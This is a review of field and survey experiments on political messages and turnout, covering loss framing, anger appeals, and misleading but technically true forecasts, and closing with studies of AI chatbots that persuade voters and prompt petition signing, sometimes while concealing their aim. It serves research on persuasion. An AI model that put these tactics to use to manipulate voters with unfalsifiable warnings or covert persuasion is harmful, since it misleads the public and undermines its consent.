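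The analysis covered about 2,100 people per message, all of whom had voted at least once before. Compared with a call about grocery shopping, the hopeful script raised turnout by 2.4 percentage points and the fearful one by 2.2. The difference between the two scripts was 0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2.

In the second trial, the Mississippi Center for Voter Information mailed people their own voting history before the November 2014 general election. Everybody in the trial had voted in some of the listed elections and missed others, so the letters could truthfully highlight either. Letters saying "We noticed you voted" in a particular year raised turnout by 3.1 percentage points, and letters saying "We noticed you didn't vote" raised it by 3.7. Each version went to 7,000 people, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

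Earlier results were mixed. Gerber and colleagues' table of previous trials includes one that compared pride with shame about the reader's own voting record, and shame did better. Mann and colleagues cite another in which shame did better, though the advantage depended on who received the message. When the messages described how other people had voted, one trial favored the negative version, another favored the positive version and a third had mixed results. In two survey studies, people said they were more likely to vote after a positive message, but the turnout trials do not show the same preference, which is a reason to be careful with surveys.

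A rough average of the results from the calls about jobs, the hope and fear calls and the Mississippi letters, with more weight on the more precise estimates, puts negative wording ahead by about 0.6 points (95% range about −0.3 to 1.5). This average is only a guide because the messages were about different things. It is consistent with a small advantage that no single trial was large enough to confirm, and even 0.6 points would matter to a national campaign.

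European evidence also suggests that differences between frames are small. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Can Governments Use Get Out The Vote Letters to Solve Europe's Turnout Crisis?*, tested eight letters based on the calculus of voting and prospect theory. Some letters made a positive appeal to take part in deciding, and some made a negative appeal not to let others decide. The letters raised turnout slightly, with little difference between them.

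### Imagining an opponent's pleasure

Appeals to anger have done better than loss frames, at least in one unusual form. Most earlier research found either that angry people participate more in politics or that people said they would after researchers made them angry. Neither finding shows that a campaign can get someone to vote next week by making them angry today. In one field experiment that Huber and colleagues describe, Facebook ads meant to make Democrats angry at Republicans over health coverage and the economy drew more clicks than frightening or neutral ads. But the experiment measured clicks, which take far less effort than voting.

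Huber and colleagues tested a folded letter. On the outside, they asked the reader to think of a person in politics she "can't stand", and to open the letter only once she had someone in mind. Inside, they wrote, "Imagine how happy they'll be if people like you don't vote." They call this the gloating villain. They also tested three other letters, which featured a villain disappointed that the reader had voted, a respected figure happy that she had, and a respected figure disappointed that she hadn't.

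The first trial took place in Mississippi in November 2014, with 5,000 people assigned each letter. Turnout was 26.9% among people who got no letter.

| Who reacts, and how | Effect on turnout (points) |
|---|---|
| Disliked person, happy if the reader doesn't vote | +1.7 |
| Respected person, happy if she votes | +1.0 |
| Disliked person, disappointed if she votes | +0.7 |
| Respected person, disappointed if she doesn't vote | 0.0 |

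Only the first effect was significant at the usual 5% level. The gloating letter did significantly better than the one with the disappointed hero, but did not differ significantly from the other two.

A second trial gives better evidence that the letter works. Before special elections for two Florida state House districts in June 2019, the Voter Participation Center sent the gloating letter to about 40,000 people. It sent about 40,000 others its usual "report card", which showed their own voting record and compared it with the average. Turnout was 12.6% among people who got neither mailing, and each mailing raised it by 1.3 percentage points.

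In Mississippi, the letter with the gloating villain was less effective than letters about people's own voting records. All of these letters were part of the same trial as the "We noticed you" letters and shared its control group of 210,940 people. The letters about voting records raised turnout by 3.1 and 3.7 percentage points, about twice the effect of the gloating villain, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

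Huber and colleagues argue that anger leads people to vote when voting offers a way to resolve it. The reader expects to be angry if she stays home and lets the villain gloat, and voting spares her that anger. This resembles anticipated regret, which researchers have since tried to evoke with AI. In a survey of 2,297 people, those shown the gloating message expected the most anger, but they exceeded the next group by only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 6, just short of statistical significance. Another survey found that writing about what made them angry in politics angered people more than the gloating message did. The gloating message was distinctive in that people expected to feel smug after voting.

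The letter can make a reader angry without lying to her, because it contains no forecast and hardly any claim. She chooses the villain and imagines the reaction herself. The opponents of Measure 5 could use the same approach by asking patients to imagine how pleased the measure's backers will be if the patients stay home. These trials don't show whether adding a prediction about the clinic would help. A prediction might also lead readers to argue with the letter. Huber and colleagues leave open whether stronger anger would bring out more voters or provoke a backlash.

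### Attacks on candidates

Comparing two messages can mislead unless both are also compared with no message. Barton and colleagues show this in *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout*, which reports a trial with two Democratic candidates for a county legislature in 2010. In June, the candidates mailed their party's voters either a letter about their own qualifications or one about the opponent's faults. Both letters asked for support and enclosed a contribution card.

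In November, turnout was 3.8 points higher among people who received the negative letter than among those who received the positive one. But the negative letter did not significantly raise turnout over no letter in either district, and the positive letter significantly lowered it in one of them. A campaign that tested only the two letters would have chosen to attack the opponent and believed it was gaining votes, when it may only have been avoiding a harmful letter.

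It is also strange that a pleasant letter in June would keep people home in November. Barton and colleagues found that the groups had not differed in turnout at any of the previous four elections, which makes a faulty comparison less likely but doesn't rule out chance. The negative letter also raised no more money than the positive one, with donation rates of 0.7% and 0.9%.

Each of these trials tested a small dose of campaigning. One pollster compared such research to giving people a single potato chip and testing whether their health had changed. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a more sustained campaign. In 2020, the left-leaning nonprofit Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertising in five battleground states to turn voters against Donald Trump and toward Joe Biden. Many of its 536 advertisements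 promoted news articles, and much of the material, especially early on, attacked Trump.

Acronym withheld its advertising from a random set of voters, and the researchers later compared turnout among 1,711,547 people in the advertising group with turnout among 287,735 people in the held-out group. Facebook matched only about 60% of the advertising group to accounts, and those people received an average of 754 advertisements. The effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.12), and Aggarwal and colleagues could rule out an average effect larger than about a third of a point in either direction. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* corrects five details without changing any conclusion.

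The average may combine two opposite effects. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model rated as leaning toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump. The difference was statistically significant, but neither change is well established on its own. The researchers had planned to compare people by party registration, but it was missing for 72% of them. They switched to the model's score after seeing early voting data but before seeing final turnout.

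If the pattern is real, an attack may help a campaign partly by discouraging the other side. This is expensive, though. Aggarwal and colleagues' figures imply a cost of about $670 for each extra voter among Biden leaners, counting only the money spent on that group. The trial concerned persuasion in a presidential race with heavy advertising on all sides, and it left out people over 55. It did not test warnings of loss specifically, but it gives a reason to doubt that a campaign could raise turnout much just by using AI to produce hundreds of messages per person.

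*Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* reports a trial that comes closer to testing a warning about who will win. It involved 83,800 people in New Hampshire, where voters who have not declared a party may vote in either party's primary. A political action committee urged undeclared voters who probably preferred Democrats to vote in the Republican primary to stop a candidate they feared. Their turnout in that primary rose. Fear of the candidate may be the reason. But some of these voters may not have thought of voting in the primary of a party they oppose, so any message suggesting it could have had some effect.

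### Telling people the race is close

Campaigns often combine a warning about policy with a warning that the race is nearly lost. The second warning can change voters' estimate of p, the chance that one vote decides the result. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) tested whether changing that estimate changes turnout. In one trial, they showed people polls with either a close race or a clear lead. People changed their estimates, though they still overestimated the chance of a very close result. Their turnout did not change. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little sign that information about closeness affects turnout.

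*Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) reports a phone trial in seven states. Callers described a class of contests as having been decided by either a smaller or a larger number of votes. The message with the smaller number raised turnout more than the one with the larger number, and more than a standard reminder.

The designs may explain some of the disagreement. Biggers and colleagues described contests in general because, they note, news that a particular race is close can change what people believe about its candidates or its importance. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs. The phone result gives campaigns some reason to mention past close contests, which they can do truthfully. But neither study was designed to test a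 warning that the reader's own side is about to lose.

### Results by what was at stake

The results look more consistent when the trials are grouped by what the message told readers they might lose or should worry about.

| What the message put at stake | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and clean water | Mann and colleagues, calls to voters | Loss script 0.8 points ahead of gain script, not significant |
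| Environmental rules | Mann and colleagues, calls to a governor | One of three trials favored loss; its repeat did not |
| The climate | Levine and Kline, emails | Loss frame lowered petition signing |
| Harm if Republicans held power | The 2014 letter in Gerber and Green's review | No rise in turnout, despite listing voting records |
| A feared candidate's nomination | *Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* | Turnout rose |
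| An opposing candidate's faults | Barton and colleagues, letters | 3.8 points ahead of a positive letter, no significant gain over no letter |
| Trump's record and character | Aggarwal and colleagues, online advertising | No average effect |
| The reader's good voting record | Environmental Voter Project, mail and postcards | +0.8 points by mail; +1.3 to +1.5 in three of six postcard trials |
| Low turnout, or the reader's own missed elections | Gerber and colleagues, calls and letters | +2.2 and +3.7 points, about the same as positive versions |
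| An opponent's pleasure at the reader's absence | Huber and colleagues, letters | +1.7 and +1.3 points |
| A close contest | Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues; Biggers and colleagues | No effect in the first study, a rise in the second |

Messages about the reader's own conduct produce more dependable gains. Whether she votes determines what her voting record shows and whether the politician she likes least can gloat, but it almost never determines what happens to a clinic. The New Hampshire trial is the main exception, and it suggests that a warning about an outcome can work when it also gives people an unfamiliar way to act.

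None of these trials tested an extreme or misleading forecast against turnout records, and no published field experiment appears to have done so. Huber and colleagues observed in their study of the Connecticut stakes letters that campaigns' appeals often stretch credibility and that scholars have avoided testing them. A university researcher cannot comfortably deceive thousands of voters just before an election, and a charity that lends its name to such a trial risks its reputation. A campaign could run the test privately, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

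The gap matters because the effects of the mild messages in these trials are a poor guide to the effects of extreme ones. A forecast that the county will close every clinic might alarm people into voting, but it might also seem absurd or remind them of their own troubles.

The Acronym trial suggests a way to find out. Its researchers added no advertisements and only withheld, from a random group, those the organization had planned to show them. A researcher could do the same with a campaign that already intends to send extreme warnings, so that the trial would reduce the number of voters misled. The campaign would have to agree to withhold the warnings from some of its own supporters until after the election.

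## Survey experiments on how people react to political predictions

Researchers can test how people react to a political prediction far more easily in a survey than in an election. They show the prediction to a randomly chosen part of the sample and ask everyone what they believe, how they feel and what they plan to do. The main experiment of this kind suggests that a plain denial does little to counter a warning people already find plausible, though the result is uncertain. Surveys are a poorer guide to turnout, partly because angry nonvoters are more likely than other nonvoters to say they voted.

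### Why campaigns make predictions

Political forecasts are slow and difficult to check. Jerit notes that the politicians who made a forecast may no longer be in power by the time anyone can judge it. Both sides can therefore exaggerate with little risk. She quotes William Riker, co-author of the standard model of voting, who wrote in 1990 that campaigners on each side emphasize the "dreadful consequences" of losing.

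Jerit explains how a prediction changes opinion with a formula from psychology:

attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad a person finds one consequence of a policy, and each w is how likely she thinks that consequence is. In other research on framing, w is how important she finds it. A loss frame is meant to make v more negative, while a forecast is meant to raise w.

Suppose a voter rates the closing of her clinic at −10 and a lower tax bill at +4. She thinks Measure 5 is certain to cut her taxes and has a 50% chance of closing the clinic. Her attitude is −5 + 4, or −1, so she opposes the measure. If its supporters deny that the clinic will close and she lowers her estimate to 45%, her attitude is −0.5 and she still opposes it. They would have to lower her estimate below 40% to change her mind. They could instead tell her that lower taxes will bring a grocery store to her neighborhood,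 without disputing that the clinic might close. If she rates the store at +3 and thinks it 50% likely, her attitude rises from −1 to +0.5.

### The experiment on Social Security accounts

Jerit tested both kinds of reply using a proposal to let Americans invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. She combined two national online surveys from late 2006, one of 1,154 people and one of 1,000. A control group read only a sentence describing the proposal. Two groups also read one prediction, either critics' warning that people could end up with less money or supporters' promise that they could end up with more. Four more groups read one of these predictions and then a reply, either the opposite prediction or a different argument.

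The two surveys used different arguments. In the larger one, supporters answered the warning by saying that people could leave the money in their accounts to their children. Critics answered the promise by saying that the plan would end guaranteed retirement income and reduce future benefits. In the smaller survey, supporters said that Social Security was financially unsound, and critics said that the change could cost $2 trillion.

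Everybody then rated the proposal. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors in parentheses. The control group's average was .45 (.03).

| First prediction | No reply | Opposite prediction | Different argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of loss | .41 (.03) | .42 (.02) | .48 (.03) |
| Promise of gain | .53 (.03) | .45 (.02) | .49 (.03) |

Jerit concludes that when people already think an outcome is likely, denying it is no better than saying nothing, while changing the subject helps. Her respondents did expect losses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group in one survey rated the likelihood of ending up with less money at .52, and the control group in the other rated the likelihood of ending up with more at .37. The warning did not significantly change how likely people thought a loss was. The promise had more room to raise expectations, and it increased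 the expected likelihood of a gain to .49.

If she is right, the supporters of Measure 5 should talk about taxes instead of spending their money on texts saying that the clinic will stay open.

### How firm the result is

The denial raised support from .41 to .42. The standard error of that difference is about .036, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of .06 to a rise of .08. The warning had lowered support by only .04, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range for the denial's effect includes both zero and a full reversal of that drop, so it is difficult to show that the denial failed.

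In a simple comparison, changing the subject raised support by .07, with a standard error of about .042, which is just short of statistical significance. The effect is significant in Jerit's own model, which allows for differences between the surveys and treats the answers as ordered categories. But the difference between the two replies, .42 against .48, could be due to chance. So could the difference between warnings and promises, even though denying the promise clearly lowered support, by .08.

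Every group that read the argument about inheritance also read the warning. Some people may have liked the idea of leaving money to their children, in which case the argument would have raised support even without the warning. An argument that changes the subject can win back support without correcting a false belief. This matters little to a campaign that only wants votes, but more to anyone who hopes that rival speech will correct a misleading forecast.

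The denial was also weak, because it and the warning could both be true. Supporters of Measure 5 could instead say that no official has proposed closing the clinic and that the county board has not voted on it, which would be stronger and easier to check. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of how correction systems treat true claims, cites meta-analyses and experiments in several countries in which corrections reduced belief in false claims, as well as evidence that confirming accurate content can strengthen belief in it. The clinic text contains no false statement to correct, but its readers may assume that somebody has proposed a closure, and a reply can correct that assumption without making a forecast.

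Before the 2020 presidential election, about nine in ten supporters of each candidate told the Pew Research Center that the other's victory would bring "lasting harm" to the country, according to Neuroscience News' *Angry Politicians Make Angry Voters*. By Jerit's reasoning, a denial would not have swayed these people. A new warning could not have raised their expectation of harm much either, which may be one reason messages about the stakes of an election so often fail to raise turnout.

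### Anger and worry

A prediction can also work through emotion. Across four issues, the negative wording that Sahn and colleagues tested raised average anger from 3.06 to 3.73 on a 1-to-7 scale, and worry from 3.45 to 3.92. Other people read the same kinds of facts followed by a proposed remedy. Negative wording did not make them more willing to sign a petition or volunteer, even though promising to help in a survey takes no effort.

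Political scientists have usually expected anger to move people more than anxiety does. An angry person wants to act against whoever is to blame, while an anxious one may look for more information or withdraw. *Election night's alright for fighting* (Valentino, Brader and colleagues, 2011) reported support for this from a randomized experiment, a survey of the 2008 electorate and American election surveys going back to 1980. In the experiment, which measured what people said they might do, those who reflected on what had angered them in a campaign expressed more interest in activities such as donating money or wearing a campaign button.

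*Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout* (Phillips and Plutzer, 2023) used official voting records and found a different result. It drew on four surveys of 1,000 Americans each, taken between 3 and 15 months before the 2018 midterm elections. People named something that made them angry and something that worried them, and rated how strongly they felt. Among the 2,027 people the researchers could match to voter files, worry predicted turnout but anger did not reliably do so, after accounting for whether each person had voted in 2016.

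For the anger question, half the sample had to name something in "American politics today" that made them angry, and the other half had to name something that "has recently been in the news". In the group asked about politics, anger and worry both predicted voting. Among people in that group who had skipped the 2016 election, estimated turnout was 12% for those with middling worry and 19% for those with the most, and the figures for anger were the same. In the group asked about the news, neither emotion had a detectable link to turnout, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

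For the worry question, people said what worried them most about where America was headed in the next 12 months, so each answer was a small political forecast. This makes worry more relevant than anger to a text about a clinic that could close. JOP Blog's *Which Feelings Make Us Vote?*, the researchers' account for general readers, suggests why worry might bring people to the polls even though it keeps them away from other kinds of politics. Worrying about which party will win is a reason to vote, even for someone who would avoid a protest for fear of arrest.

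The blog also overstates the data when it calls worry the most powerful motivator. The estimates for worry and anger did not differ significantly, and the researchers did not induce worry in anyone. People who follow politics closely may both worry more and vote more, and controlling for past turnout removes only part of that problem. The letters about a gloating opponent remain better evidence that a message can raise turnout by provoking an emotion, because their recipients were chosen at random.

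Other research has not settled the matter. *The effects of emotions on online political participation*, a systematic review, found that anger and fear were mostly associated with more participation. Anxiety was associated with more participation in democracies and less under authoritarian governments.

### When people say they voted

Phillips and Plutzer also estimated how many of the 276 people whose records showed that they had not voted in 2018 would claim to have voted. Among those who had also skipped the 2016 election, the estimated share rose from 23% at middling anger to 36% at the highest level. For enthusiasm it rose from 31% to 55%, and for worry from 26% to 32%, though the difference for worry was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated their main analysis using people's own reports instead of the records, the apparent effects of anger and enthusiasm on turnout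 were two to three times as large.

A likely reason is that people with strong political feelings are more ashamed of not having voted. They may also overstate their plans before an election, though this study did not test that. If they do, a campaign that compares its texts by asking an online panel "How likely are you to vote?" could choose the text that makes people angriest, even if another would bring out more voters.

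People also sometimes vote after planning to abstain. In Turkey, according to *What leads to voting despite intention to abstain*, negative campaigning and a sense of injustice led some people to do this by stirring anger and moral outrage. A survey of voting intentions taken before those emotions built up would have missed their effect.

### Misleading headlines that were not false

Jerit's respondents all read what she assigned them. Outside a survey, the damage a misleading message does depends on both how many people see it and how it affects each of them. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined these two factors in a 2024 *Science* study of COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook.

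The researchers first showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each one changed their intention to get vaccinated. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they could reliably predict a headline's effect from how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. They then used language-processing software and ratings from a separate group of people to predict the effects of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Finally, they combined each link's predicted effect with the number of users who had seen it.

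CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, gives figures for a rough version of the calculation. Seeing false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation drew 8.7 million views among about 233 million American users, or 0.037 views per user. Multiplying the two gives a drop of about 0.06 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05. The researchers estimated that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine caused a drop of 2.28 points, 46 times as large.

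The flagged links did more harm per view, but the unflagged stories reached far more people. The most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* article with a headline reporting that "a healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The headline was accurate, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. It was viewed 54.9 million times, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

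These estimates concern what people intended to do, so they share the weakness of surveys about voting. They also depend on extending results from 130 headlines to thousands of others. Some unflagged stories may also be false, because fact-checkers may have missed them. But the gap is 46 to 1, so these errors would have to be large for flagged falsehoods to be the bigger problem.

The headline about the doctor resembles the clinic text because both leave the reader to draw the alarming conclusion herself. Suppose the false version of the warning says the county board has already voted to close the clinic. If it convinces 10 of every 100 readers that the clinic is doomed, but reaches only 2,000 people before complaints force the campaign to withdraw it, it misleads 200 people. If the "could" version convinces only 4 in 100 but goes to 50,000, it misleads 2,000. The comparison with Facebook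 is imperfect because a campaign pays for each text and decides how many to send, so the vaguer version reaches more people only if somebody stops the false one.

### Repeated warnings

All of these experiments tested single messages or headlines, so they can't show whether senders lose credibility when they keep predicting disasters that never happen. To lose credibility this way, a sender would need voters to see a forecast fail, and if Measure 5 is defeated, its opponents can say that they saved the clinic.

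Jerit raises another possible harm, which she did not measure. People who keep hearing contradictory predictions may become ambivalent or stop trusting either side. Honest warnings about the clinic's budget from the opponents of Measure 5 might then persuade fewer people too.

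## Experiments with AI-written, tailored and conversational messages

The opponents of Measure 5 could use a language model to write their text about the clinic, tailor it to each reader, or answer readers who reply. Researchers tested all three uses in 2025 and 2026. AI-written messages changed people's opinions, and tailoring them added little. Conversations usually changed opinions more than the messages did. They also got people to sign petitions and give money, though the researchers had paid those people to take part. No published trial appears to have checked the effects of AI-written messages against voting records.

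### Writing a message

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people. Those who read AI-written messages changed their views more than a control group did, even on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

The size of the change varies between studies. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against Americans' existing views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. Its messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, similar to the effect of human-written arguments in comparable studies. A larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), included 200-word messages by two later models. Its figures imply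 that reading one of these messages raised agreement by about 7 points on a 0–100 scale.

A campaign with capable writers therefore has little reason to expect AI to write a much better text. AI does make it cheap to write thousands of different texts, but this is useful only if different readers need different ones.

### Tailoring a message to its reader

Argyle and colleagues tested whether tailoring makes AI-written messages more persuasive, with 1,862 people in the immigration study and 1,819 in the education study. For some participants, the researchers gave GPT-4 their answers to questions about age, religion, income, occupation, party and other characteristics, and told it to use this information in its message without mentioning it. These tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones, and the studies were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points.

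Hackenburg and colleagues could detect much smaller differences. They gave AI models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained some models on further details such as age and party. Across all their methods, personalization added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation (95% range 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than one point.

Earlier studies of microtargeting, or sending different political messages to different groups, had mixed results. Argyle and colleagues cite one by Hackenburg and Margetts that found little gain from tailoring AI-written messages, and others that found significant gains. In a 2023 study, Tappin and colleagues tested messages in advance to pick the best one for each group. On one issue, both the targeted messages and a randomly chosen message moved opinion, but on an immigration policy only the targeted messages clearly did.

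Tailoring can help only if different messages work best on different people. Researchers dispute how much people differ in this way, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Suppose half the voters in the county use the clinic. A text about the clinic raises opposition to Measure 5 by 4 points among patients and 3 points among everyone else, while a text about road repairs raises it by 3 points among patients and 3.5 among everyone else. If the campaign sends everyone the clinic text, it gains 3.5 points on average. If it sends each group the text that works better on them, it gains 3.75, so tailoring adds 0.25 points. If the campaign puts one voter in five in the wrong group, the average gain falls to 3.6 and tailoring adds only 0.1 points.

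The content of the messages suggests another reason. Argyle and colleagues had an AI model summarize each message in a sentence, and found that the tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments in different words. A good generic message may already contain the argument that would work best on most readers. In a conversation, a person also reveals what she cares about as she types, so giving the AI facts about her in advance may add little.

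Despite these averages, personal data may still help a campaign decide whom to contact, for example by leaving out people who were going to vote anyway.

### Holding a conversation

Conversation makes a larger difference than tailoring. In the *Science* study, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged typed messages with one of 19 AI models and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

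Argyle and colleagues found that six-turn conversations were about as persuasive as a single message, although their design could have detected an advantage for conversation as large as the one in the British study. GPT-4 made much the same arguments whether or not people could reply. Conversation may help mainly by letting the AI add more arguments.

The *Science* study supports that explanation. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was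 associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

AI now persuades better than skilled people, perhaps because it can produce such claims so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare, but AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In an earlier study, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of people, both immediately and five weeks later.

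More claims also meant more errors. Across the *Science* study, 81% of the AI models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to use information and 78% when they gave it other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Newer models may make fewer errors. In the contest with debaters, some models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate. But whether participants in that study thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

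Given these findings, a campaign has little reason to rely on an unfalsifiable forecast to change minds. "Your clinic could close" contains no checkable claim, and conversations with many checkable claims were the most persuasive. An AI model arguing against Measure 5 would do better to explain how the county funds the clinic, what else the budget pays for and what happened after similar tax caps elsewhere. Some of those statements might be false, and critics could expose the false ones.

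The accuracy figures also don't account for forecasts that can't be proven false. If a chatbot told patients only that the clinic could close, that waiting times might double and that a neighbor might die on the way to a distant hospital, a fact-checker could not score any of its claims as false. A rule requiring campaign chatbots to be factually accurate could push them toward this kind of message.

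### Conversations about candidates and the intention to vote

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested conversations in which AI models argued for a candidate during elections in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. In the American experiment, which had 2,306 participants, about six minutes with an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of political advertisements, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI.

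*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports a larger effect for a ballot measure. In a related experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, AI moved opinion by more than 10 points. Voters usually know which party they prefer, but many have no firm opinion on a measure they have just heard of, so Measure 5 is probably closer to the Massachusetts case than to a presidential race.

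In this study too, facts made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on intended votes for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre fell from 7.2 to 2.5 points. In all three countries, AI models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the right-leaning candidate. Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A chatbot that concealed its aim might have had a different effect.

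The study also asked participants how likely they were to vote. Among Trump supporters, those who had talked with a pro-Trump AI rated their chance of voting 2.2 points higher than those who had talked with a pro-Harris one. Among Harris supporters, the difference was 2.1 points in favor of the pro-Harris AI. Many participants could not give a higher answer after the conversation because they had already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among those who started below 100%, the differences were 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

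The results from the other two countries were weaker. In Canada, neither candidate's AI significantly raised the stated likelihood of voting among his supporters. In Poland, the AI raised it by 4.4 points among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski but not among supporters of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki.

The result for Trzaskowski's supporters disappeared when the AI did not personalize its arguments. This is a rare sign that tailoring might matter more for mobilization than for persuasion. But the pattern appeared for only one of the two candidates, and the researchers tested many combinations of candidate and strategy, so it may be due to chance.

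All of these figures measure what people said they would do, and a conversation that strengthens political feelings may raise stated intentions more than it raises turnout.

### Getting people to sign a petition

The best evidence that AI can prompt political action comes from two experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Most people then had a typed conversation with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign, without revealing this aim. A control group talked with AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations took about seven minutes.

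Everyone could then sign the petition. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition and submitted the form. This is a much better measure than a survey answer, because someone who only wanted to please the researchers would have had to give their real name to a campaign group.

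In the first experiment, in September 2025, the AI conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organization about 8 pence more of their bonus for taking part. In the second, in March 2026, signing rose by 19.7 points. Two of the four AI models in the second experiment were newer, and some of the petitions and most of the persuasion strategies were different, so it is hard to tell what caused the larger effect. The change in strategies can't be the whole reason, because instructing the AI to give information about the issue, which the researchers did both times, raised signing by about 12 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second.

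The second experiment assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies. The published text gives exact figures for four strategies, and the figures for the other four fall within a known range.

| Strategy | What the researchers told the AI to do | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the others | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
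| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how she would feel if she failed to act | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labeling | Describe her as someone who acts on her values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
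| Information on the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller gaps could be. Every strategy worked, and the researchers conclude that the main obstacle to using AI this way is probably getting people into the conversation.

### Changing minds and prompting action

The strategies that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Information about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign. In both experiments, opinions changed most in the conditions where people reported learning the most (r = 0.87 and 0.85), but reported learning had no clear relationship with signing.

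Hackenburg and colleagues also compared each condition's effect on opinions with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few conditions. The second is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The ranking of the information strategy is stronger evidence, since it held in a planned comparison with the other strategies.

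The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. This matches the distinction between persuasion and mobilization. A supporter who has not signed may need a push or help finding a moment to sign, and more reasons to support the petition may not provide either.

If the same is true of voting, a campaign can't ask a panel which warning is most convincing and assume that one will raise turnout. The trials on climate activism also suggested this, since loss-framed arguments could persuade people and still make them less likely to act.

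### What this implies for loss frames

These experiments didn't compare a loss frame with a gain frame, so they don't measure the effect of loss wording. Two of the strategies they tested are similar to loss warnings. Emotional activation resembles the angrier kind of warning about the clinic, and anticipated regret has the reader picture a loss. But the regret is about her own failure to act, so this strategy is more like the letter about a gloating opponent, which raised turnout, than a forecast about a tax cap.

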